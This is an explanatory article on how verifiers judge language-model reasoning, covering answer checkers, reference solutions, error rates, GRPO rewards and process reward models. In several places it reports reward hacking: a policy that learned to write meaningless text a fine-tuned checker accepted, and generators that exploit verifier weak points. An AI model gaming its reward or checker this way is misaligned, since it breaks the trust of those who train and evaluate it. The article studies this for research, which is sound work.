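# Verifying AI Reasoning with Reference Solutions and Step-by-Step Feedback

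## What does a verifier look at, and what is a false positive?

Large language models solve problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing a response, usually a series of intermediate steps followed by a result. A response can read well and still be wrong, and one early mistake can invalidate every step after it. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether a response is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes three families. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and test whether it equals the one in an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example a computer program that has to pass a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the response and return a verdict or a score.

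Human experts can do this job well, but they are slow and expensive, as *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) points out. The volume is also large. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained its model on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses for each, so one pass through the set takes more than nine million verdicts. Proof assistants such as Lean offer certainty by checking every inference in a formal proof, but people write, teach and read most mathematics in ordinary prose, so a verifier for that work has to handle prose.

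### Three uses of a verdict

One use of a verifier is *best-of-n selection*, in which a model samples several responses to the same problem, the verifier ranks them, and the system returns the top one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) uses 100 samples. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a verifier that scores every response too high can still pick well.

Researchers can also use a verdict to train the model that wrote the response, which they then call the *policy*. The verdict serves as a reward, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. A mistaken verdict in training affects how the policy behaves on other problems, while one in selection affects only a single answer. The policy may even learn to get more reward by exploiting the verifier's errors than by solving the task better, which is called *reward hacking*.

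The remaining use is deciding whether to try again. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a loop in which a prover proposes a proof and stops if the verifier accepts it. Otherwise, the verifier returns evidence of the problem and its location in the proof, and the prover tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Such a loop carries some of the danger of training. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) observes that a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can end up searching for candidates that exploit the verifier's weak points.

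### What the verifier receives

Every verifier receives the problem and the response, and its designers choose what else, if anything, to give it. We can illustrate the options with a very easy question: "What is the area of a circle with radius 2?"

| Given with the problem | What it contains | For the circle |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | No outside help | Nothing further |
| Reference answer | The correct final result, without working | 4π |
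| Reference solution | A complete correct derivation or proof | Area = πr² = π × 2² = 4π |
| Marking scheme | A list, specific to this problem, of what earns or loses points | Perhaps one point for the formula πr² and one for the value |

A verifier that sees only the response has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject, either to follow the argument or to solve the problem itself and compare answers. A reference answer reduces much of this work to comparing two results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the reference answer as an optional input to a verifier rather than part of its definition. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both setups. In each, a language model writes an analysis and then a score, and the only difference is that the reference-based judge is also given a correct solution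 and told to base its judgement on it.

Checking only the final answer may not be enough when a problem requires a proof. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that certain digits always exceed a given number, so a verifier has no final answer to compare and must assess the argument. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all pairs of integers with a certain property. It has a final answer, but a response can state the right pairs without proving anything.

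For such problems, Ma and colleagues give the grader a reference solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. Their example scheme is for another 2025 olympiad problem, a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing from this that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for proving that this rules out a full set of distinct real roots. A response with a flawed proof of the last claim can get at most five points out of seven, and one that merely states theorems gets none. A language model wrote these schemes from the reference solutions, so they mostly reorganise the content of those solutions and add a judgement about how much each part is worth.

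Reference solutions and marking schemes describe particular routes to the result, but a correct response may take a different one, so graders need a rule for unfamiliar arguments. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to write proofs, puts mathematical validity first, above the marking scheme. It treats the reference solution as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that the solution shows what is enough for a proof but other valid proofs are also acceptable.

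### Whole responses and single steps

A verifier can grade a whole response or each step in it, and this choice is separate from what the verifier receives as input. The standard terms describe *reward models*, which are learned verifiers whose scores are used to select responses or train a policy. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives the whole response one score and is trained on labels that record whether the final answer was right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each reasoning step and is trained on step labels from people or automatic procedures. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds on school arithmetic problems.

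A step grader can work without any reference. The PRM in *ScalePRM* (2025) takes only the problem and the solution. It labels each step "correct" or "incorrect", then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The grader in *Step-KTO* (2025) is also given the correct answer, and labels each step positive or negative. *ExpRL* (2026) supplies a full reference solution. Its judge extracts two to six checkpoints from that solution, then rates a step from 1 to 5 according to whether it establishes, supports or contradicts one of them.

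These graders also use slightly different criteria. *ScalePRM* grades whether a step is correct, while *ExpRL* grades whether it is a productive move towards the reference solution. A true but pointless step could pass under the first criterion and score poorly under the second.

It also matters whether the reference is used to label training data or to score new responses. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their ORM on labels from an automatic check of the final answer, but the ORM has no answer key when it scores a new response. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, human annotators had a reference solution when they looked for the first major mistake in each solution, but the PRM trained on their labels scored solutions without one.

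### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Suppose a verifier judges 200 responses, of which 80 are correct and 120 are wrong. For now, "correct" means only that the final answer is right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verifier accepts | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Verifier rejects | 8 | 108 | 116 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 12 wrong responses that the verifier accepts are *false positives*, and the 8 right responses that it rejects are *false negatives*. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, 12 out of 120, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects, 8 out of 80, also 10%. *Recall* is the share of right responses that it accepts, 72 out of 80, or 90%, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

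*Precision* is the fraction of accepted responses that are right. The verifier accepted 84 responses, and 72 of them were right, so its precision is about 86%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* tries to keep the remaining fraction, here 14%, low. It uses the statistical term *false discovery rate* for the expected fraction of accepted responses that a perfect judge would reject.

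Precision depends on how hard the problems are, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the policy gives 200 responses to harder problems and only 20 are right. With both error rates still at 10%, the verifier accepts 18 right responses and 18 wrong ones, so precision drops to 50%. We can therefore learn little about accepted responses from a low false positive rate unless we also know how often the policy succeeds.

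### A right answer or sound reasoning?

All these numbers depend on a standard of correctness, and the literature uses two. A solution can meet one and fail the other, as in the circle example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether verifiers detect flawed derivations. (A 2025 training method of the same name is unrelated.) A model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π. The answer is correct because the area formula, πr², also gives 4π, but the derivation is wrong. The formulas agree at no other positive radius; at radius 3, the same method would give 6π, while the area is 9π.

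A verifier that compares the final answer with the reference accepts this response. That verdict is correct if the standard is a right answer, but it is a false positive if the standard is sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues call a response with a right final answer and a flawed derivation a *lucky guess*. Their benchmark gives each response one label for the answer alone and an overall label, which is positive only when sound reasoning leads to the right answer.

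In this example, the model typed its result as "4pi", and a rule-based checker rejected it because it failed to match that with "4π". The rejection is a false negative if only the final answer matters, but it is correct if the reasoning must also be sound. However, the checker rejected the solution only because of its notation, and would have rejected a flawless derivation that ended in the same characters.

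A model can reach a right answer by luck in other ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "false positive" for a right answer reached by an unsound process. It gives the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A model may also compute x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. In what the paper calls a miracle step, a confused derivation breaks off and the correct expression appears. These flaws differ in seriousness. The sign error might be a slip in otherwise competent work, while crossing out the sixes is a method that fails on almost all other fractions.

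Changing the standard changes the error rates even when every verdict stays the same. Suppose 16 of the 80 right answers in the table above are lucky guesses, and the verifier accepted 12 of those guesses.

| | Sound reasoning, right answer | Lucky guess | Wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verifier accepts | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 4 | 108 |

Now 136 responses fail the standard and the verifier accepts 24 of them, so the false positive rate rises from 10% to about 18%. Precision falls from 86% to 71%, but recall rises to 94% because four of the eight earlier false negatives were lucky guesses that the verifier was right to reject.

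Some papers use "false positive rate" for another quantity. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses it for the share of right-answer responses whose reasoning is incomplete or incorrect, which here would be 16 out of 80, or 20%. Uesato and colleagues also divide by the number of right answers, but call the result the *trace error rate*. This kind of rate measures the policy, so it would be the same whichever verifier had judged the responses. It cannot be compared with an ordinary false positive rate, whose denominator is all the responses that ought to fail.

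### How a verdict becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a policy on rewards from an automatic correctness check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model, introduced the name. RLVR uses a verification function to score responses, where earlier practice used a learned model of human preferences. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. A match earns a fixed reward, 10 in *Tulu 3* and 1 in most later work, and anything else earns 0. The training objective also subtracts a penalty if the policy drifts far from the initial model. "Verifiable" refers to whatever the function checks, which for mathematics is usually only the final answer.

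A raw reward of 1 carries little information until one knows how hard the problem was. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method in *Tulu 3*, trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each response then gets an *advantage*:

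advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose only the first of four responses is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct response and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.433. The correct response gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct response more likely and that of the other three less likely.

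Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage. If two of the four responses were correct, each correct one would get only +1. Some recent work, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leaves out the division, which makes the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25. With or without the division, a group whose responses all get the same reward provides no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean.

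Because the comparison is relative, one wrong verdict affects the whole group. If the verifier also accepts one of the three wrong responses, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correct response drops from +1.73 to +1 and the wrong one rises from −0.58 to +1, so training encourages both equally. If the verifier instead rejects the one correct response, all four rewards are 0 and the group contributes nothing to training.

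When a response gets a single score, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in it. Suppose the circle solution that used 2πr is the only one of four responses to be accepted. Every token in it gets an advantage of +1.73, including those in the wrong formula. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step scores, in which a token's advantage depends on the scores of its own step and the steps after it.

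## How well can a verifier check a final answer against a reference?

Comparing a final answer with a reference answer is often easy for a computer. But models write the same quantity in many forms, and a verifier has to recognise all of them without accepting wrong answers that look similar.

### How a rule-based checker works

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, normalises it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Suppose a probability problem has the reference answer "1/2" and a response ends in "0.5". Models are usually prompted to put the final answer in a box, using the typesetting language LaTeX, so the checker extracts "0.5" from the box. Normalisation removes differences that never matter, such as extra spaces, but leaves these two strings unchanged. If the equivalence test only accepts identical strings, the checker rejects a correct answer, which is a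 false negative.

A better test compares the strings as mathematical expressions. It parses "1/2" as a fraction and "0.5" as a decimal, subtracts one from the other, and accepts the answer because the difference is zero. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a checker that accepts identical strings at once and passes other pairs to Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses the expressions and compares them with the algebra software SymPy. The paper uses this checker to compare a model's intermediate answers with its final answer, but the procedure is the same with a reference answer.

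Parsing is not always enough to decide whether two answers match. The numbers 1/3 and 0.333 differ by about 0.0003, and whether that matters depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers to an exact computation, although the rounded one may be fine in an applied problem. In another of its examples, the reference is "6.79Nm" and the response gives only "6.79". The missing unit is harmless because the question asks for a torque in newton metres, but a checker cannot determine that from the two answers alone.

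### How often rules reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each problem, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether the final answer matched the reference. They also had two people label 1,000 examples, and the agreement between the human labels and GPT-4o's was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

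The table gives each checker's recall on responses from one strong open reasoning model. The last row comes from a separate test on general science questions.

| Dataset | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

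Precision was at least 98% in every case, so an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. The VERL checker does worst because it mostly compares strings, whereas the other two parse LaTeX. Its average recall on the four mathematics datasets is 86%, against 93% for Math-Verify, so using a better library fixes a large part of the problem there. On the science questions, even the best of the three rejects about four in ten correct answers.

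A human marker would readily accept some of the rejected answers. One problem asks for an angle, the reference is π/4, and the response gives 45°. Another asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon meet. The reference is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the response gives the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as the model writing the responses gets stronger. They explain that only strong models solve the harder problems, whose answers tend to be complicated expressions that the rules fail to match. If so, a checker that was good enough for one generation of models may be noticeably worse for the next.

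In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited a verifier's rejections. They generated four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math and checked them with the rule-based Prime Verifier, which belongs to the training method called PRIME, not the benchmark. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models re-examined these, and both judged the answer right in 87,000 cases (38.5%), which Xu and colleagues counted as mistaken rejections. They manually reviewed 200 of those responses and found that all but one were right.

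The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of rejected responses, which makes it easier to reconcile with the recall figures above. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 responses, 860 of them right, and a checker rejects every wrong answer but also 10% of the right ones. It rejects 140 wrong responses and 86 right ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes even though its recall is 90%. When a strong policy gives few wrong answers, there are few correct rejections, so mistaken ones can make up a large share of the total.

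The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into 31 subcategories, so writing a rule for each would take a lot of work.

### Using a language model as the checker

A model-based checker is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then decides whether the answers match. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a small reasoning model multiplied the 45 in the angle above by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the response, without needing a hand-written rule about degrees.

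These checkers usually receive little or none of the derivation. The grading prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tells the model to judge only whether the final result is equivalent to the reference, and gives it equivalence rules, such as ignoring the order of elements in a set. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) withholds the reasoning from the checker to avoid biasing it.

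Models that compare final answers with references are very accurate on ordinary cases. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) used a model from xAI for this, and a manual audit of 1,000 random cases found 99% agreement with human judgement. However, most random cases are easy. Huang and colleagues tested models only on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. On these, a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters found 59% of the right answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. A smaller model trained specifically for verification, general-verifier, found 86% of the right answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

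Huang and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of checker. Their hybrid applies the rules first and runs a model only on the answers they reject. This takes less compute than running the model every time, and it protects obvious matches from small models, which sometimes reason their way into rejecting them. On DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had a recall of only 77% on its own, well below the rules, but the hybrid reached 97%. However, a response now passes if either checker accepts it, so the model's false positives add to those of the rules, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4%.

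### Accuracy on VerifyBench

VerifyBench is the most common test for verifiers that have a reference answer. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses part of it, the questions and references come from several open datasets and the responses from 22 language models. At least two people independently labelled whether each response matches its reference. VerifyBench has 2,000 cases. VerifyBench-Hard has about 1,000 more, which were selected because strong models disagreed on them and then labelled by people.

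The accuracies below come from *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) and from Zhao and colleagues. The last column shows accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench, a similar test with 2,500 scientific cases.

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact string match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 46.7% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
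| Qwen3-32B | 94.7% | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% |

Exact matching does much better on the hard set than on the ordinary one, probably because the hard set contains more wrong responses. A checker that rejects nearly everything is right about nearly all wrong responses. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to ask for precision and recall as well.

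Larger models are usually better checkers, but the relationship is loose. Within the Qwen3 family, increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters raises the score by two points on VerifyBench and five on the hard set. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, does worse on the hard set than the smallest Qwen model in the table.

CoSineVerifier has only 4 billion parameters, but it can run Python code and convert units. Feng and colleagues built it after finding that inaccurate calculation caused the largest group of verification failures, for instance when a checker has to substitute physical constants into a formula and compare the result with a number. Their training and tools together raised the starting model's score on VerifyBench-Hard by almost eight points, from 84.1%.

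AutoVerifier, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds rules to a verifier without changing the underlying language model. It runs the verifier on 5,000 labelled examples, groups the recurring errors and drafts a rule for each group. A rule becomes code only if it causes no new errors when the system replays all the examples. A rule that fails this test can at most become advice in the model's prompt. At test time, the coded rules decide the cases they cover and leave the rest to GPT-5.4-Mini. They decided 32% of cases and never disagreed with the benchmark's labels, which suggests that rules can be very reliable if they are allowed to abstain. The rewritten prompt alone raised average accuracy over four benchmarks only from 91.0% to 91.3%, while the coded rules brought it to 93.1%.

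Zhao and colleagues also examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand. They attributed 53 to wrong labels or ambiguous questions and 27 to the verifier. If those 80 are typical, verifier errors account for only a little over two of the missing seven points, and differences of a few tenths of a point between the best systems mean very little.

All of these scores come from checkers that had the reference, so they do not tell us how much accuracy the reference itself contributed.

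### Does it help to reason before judging?

Developers of large models took an early interest in checkers that reason before giving a verdict. For its Seed-Thinking-v1.5 model, ByteDance replaced a checker called Seed-Verifier, which it describes as matching characters, with Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which it describes as comparing reasoning line by line. It reports that the new checker is more than 99% accurate on its training and test sets. The team behind the Kimi model trained a mathematics checker on about 800,000 examples and also found written reasoning useful, as Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*.

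Later results are less favourable to written reasoning. Feng and colleagues tested CompassVerifier, a model trained for answer checking, with and without it. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 86.5% on VerifyBench-Hard when it reasoned first and 88.9% when it gave its verdict directly. The 7-billion-parameter version also scored two to three points lower when it reasoned. A checker already trained for the task may gain little from reasoning about whether two expressions match, unless it can also run the calculation.

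Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The largest Qwen3 model used almost 1,900 tokens per verdict, compared with 95 for CoSineVerifier and a single token for a direct verdict. Xu and colleagues tried a version of their checker that reasons first, but decided against it because it slowed training too much.

### Beyond mathematics

Rules depend on short, tidy answers, which many subjects do not have. Su and colleagues examined real exam questions and found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single number or term as the answer, which rules can check, compared with only 45.4% of questions across many subjects. They wanted to train a policy on the questions that rules cannot check as well.

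Su and colleagues took their multi-subject data from ExamQA, which has 638,000 Chinese college-level exam questions in medicine, law, economics and at least 45 other fields. The questions were multiple-choice, so they removed the wrong options and kept the right one as a free-text reference answer. They also used 773,000 school mathematics problems. In the test set, the reference answers to these problems average between 34 and 54 words and often mix the result with an explanation. The checker receives the question, the reference and only the last line of the response, and answers yes or no.

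GPT-4o and the open Qwen2.5-72B, two quite different models, agreed closely on these verdicts, with a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the other subjects. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that checking a response against an expert's answer is easier than checking it without one, which may require finding the response's first mistake. That is plausible, but both models had the reference, so their agreement doesn't show that checking without one is harder. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

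Su and colleagues then used 160,000 verdicts from the 72-billion model to train a checker a tenth of its size. The small checker worked about as well as the 72-billion model as a training reward. With one training algorithm and 30,000 problems, the policy trained with the small checker scored 63.0% in mathematics and 28.1% in the other subjects, compared with 58.5% and 26.3% for the policy trained with a rule-based reward. The gap widened at 100,000 problems, where the small checker's policy rose to 65.0% and 35.0% and the rule-based one fell to 51.7% and 16.9%.

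However, the rule in this comparison was crude. It accepted a response only if it contained the text of the reference, which is a poor test when the reference is a 40-word explanation. Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final tests, so the best policies were trained on rewards from the same model that graded them, or from a model distilled from it. The results show that a model-based reward can work in subjects where rules barely work, but its advantage over a well-made rule-based checker could be smaller.

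The reward can also reflect a model-based checker's uncertainty. Su and colleagues tried a "soft" reward based on the probability that the checker assigns to its verdict. A yes with probability 0.7 gives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, and a no with probability 0.7 gives 0.3 instead of 0. In mathematics this made almost no difference, probably because the checker nearly always assigned its verdict a high probability. In the other subjects it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and had no effect with another.

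### Why a better classifier can be a similar reward

To test whether the most accurate checker trains the best policy, Huang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify alone and with each of three hybrids. The last column shows the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run. The average score before training was 41.0.

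| Second opinion on rejections | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| General 1.5B reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Adding the general reasoning model gained 2.3 points. Fine-tuning that model slightly improved its recall but lost most of the gain, because the policy learned to write meaningless text that the checker accepted. The most accurate combination, which used general-verifier, did no better than the one with the untuned model. There was only one run for each checker, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

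This is partly because of how GRPO uses verdicts. Correcting a false negative matters most when that response is the only correct one in its group, since the group would otherwise provide no learning signal. Xu and colleagues saw this during training. Prime Verifier accepted no response for about 50% of the problems in a batch, while the share with no correct response was 35% according to the language models' labels. If a group already contains several accepted responses, accepting one more changes the advantages only a little. A policy can also adapt to a strict checker by learning to write its answers in the form the checker recognises, which takes some training but does not require the policy to get better at mathematics.

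The training results in *TinyV* are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejected, which increased training compute by only 6%. They then trained two policies on problems that tend to produce false negatives, one with this second check and one without.

| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
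|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The large gains, 10 and 6 points, are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. These averages may understate the improvement, since Prime Verifier also scored those benchmarks and would have rejected some right answers there too. Still, the repair seems to help mainly on problems with hard-to-check answers, which it was designed for.

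Better checking should therefore help most where rule-based checking performs worst. Huang and colleagues found some support for this on the science questions in WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify had a recall of only 47%. Replacing it with a hybrid verifier raised the trained policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

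A perfect answer checker would still give full marks to the circle solution from *PRIME*, which reached the right area with the wrong formula. A rule-based check rejected its answer, "4pi", only because of the notation, and TinyV and the hybrids are designed to correct such rejections. Once they do, the flawed solution earns the same reward as a sound one. Comparing answers more accurately cannot prevent this, because the mistake is in a part of the response that the checker ignores or never receives.

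## How does a verifier grade individual steps?

A verifier has to read the steps to catch a wrong formula. Most step graders are process reward models (PRMs). A typical PRM is a language model that reads the problem and the solution and predicts, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. Running a PRM takes little compute because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a single pass over the solution produces all the scores.

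Training one is harder, because every step needs a label. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM gives the step a score r, the usual training loss for that step is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.30 gives a loss of about 1.20 when the label is "good" and 0.36 when it is "bad". Training lowers the total loss by moving each score towards its label, even if the label is wrong. Answer keys provide labels for whole responses but rarely for individual steps, so much of the research on PRMs is about where to get step labels.

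### From step scores to one score

Best-of-n selection needs a single number for each solution. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90. There are several ways to combine them.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---:|
| Minimum | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.23 |
| Mean | 0.76 |
| Last step only | 0.90 |

The minimum and the product treat one bad step as enough to spoil a solution, while the mean largely hides it. The product also penalises longer solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but twenty give only 0.36. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias but found that it hardly mattered. When their PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

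The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the scores mean. Uesato and colleagues label a step by whether all the steps so far are correct, so a mistake in step 3 gives step 4 a bad label too. Multiplying these scores would count the same mistake more than once, and the last score already estimates whether the whole solution is correct.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model so that the product has a precise meaning. For each step the model predicts h, the probability that the solution goes wrong there, given that it had not gone wrong before. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is then

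S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If the four steps have h values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10, S is 0.23, the same product as before. Training raises S for solutions with a right answer. For solutions with a wrong answer, it lowers S and raises the probability that the failure happened at the labelled step.

Zhang and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary PRM and an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on the same data. They tested all three on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using solutions from a small Qwen model. With 128 solutions per problem, their model picked a correct answer for 56.6% of problems, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM and 49.2% for the ORM. With only eight solutions, the ordinary PRM did slightly better than their model, 54.2% to 53.0%.

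### Finding the first error

A PRM can also show where a solution fails. A step after the first mistake may follow logically from a false premise, so it is unclear whether to call it correct. The usual task is therefore to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, which is step 3 in the example above.

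The standard test of a verifier's ability to grade individual steps is *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first error in each, if any. A verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the step with the first error, and for an error-free one only if it flags nothing.

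ProcessBench combines the accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and the accuracy on sound ones, b, into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

A grader that correctly accepts 90% of sound solutions but locates only 10% of errors gets an F1 of 18, although the ordinary average of the two percentages is 50. A grader therefore scores badly if it is too lenient or constantly raises false alarms.

The annotations also show that 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K contain a flawed step, compared with 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH. Any method that treats a right answer as evidence of sound steps will therefore produce worse labels on harder problems.

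### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Every earlier step got a good label, and the rest got bad ones. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

To test the resulting PRM, they sampled 96 solutions to each test problem, added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and chose the answer with the largest total. This gave a wrong answer on 14.1% of problems, compared with 14.8% for an ORM and 22.3% for *majority voting*, which picks the most common answer without a reward model. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% had a flawed step with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM. Both figures come from just 200 solutions, and the raters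 disagreed too much for the difference to be meaningful.

The ORM did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions at each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

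Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their annotators rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step in each solution. This dataset, PRM800K, is still widely used. The annotators had the final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one method.

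Most of the solutions the labelers rated had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). Such a solution must contain a step the PRM misjudged, so it is more useful as training data than a wrong solution the PRM already scores low. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the ORM had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained several small reward models on the same solutions, labelled by the large PRM.

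Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels, even when the large PRM supplied both. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than labels from a final-answer check, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Step supervision thus helped both by locating errors and by removing misleading labels. The advantage was small when there were few labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw almost none.

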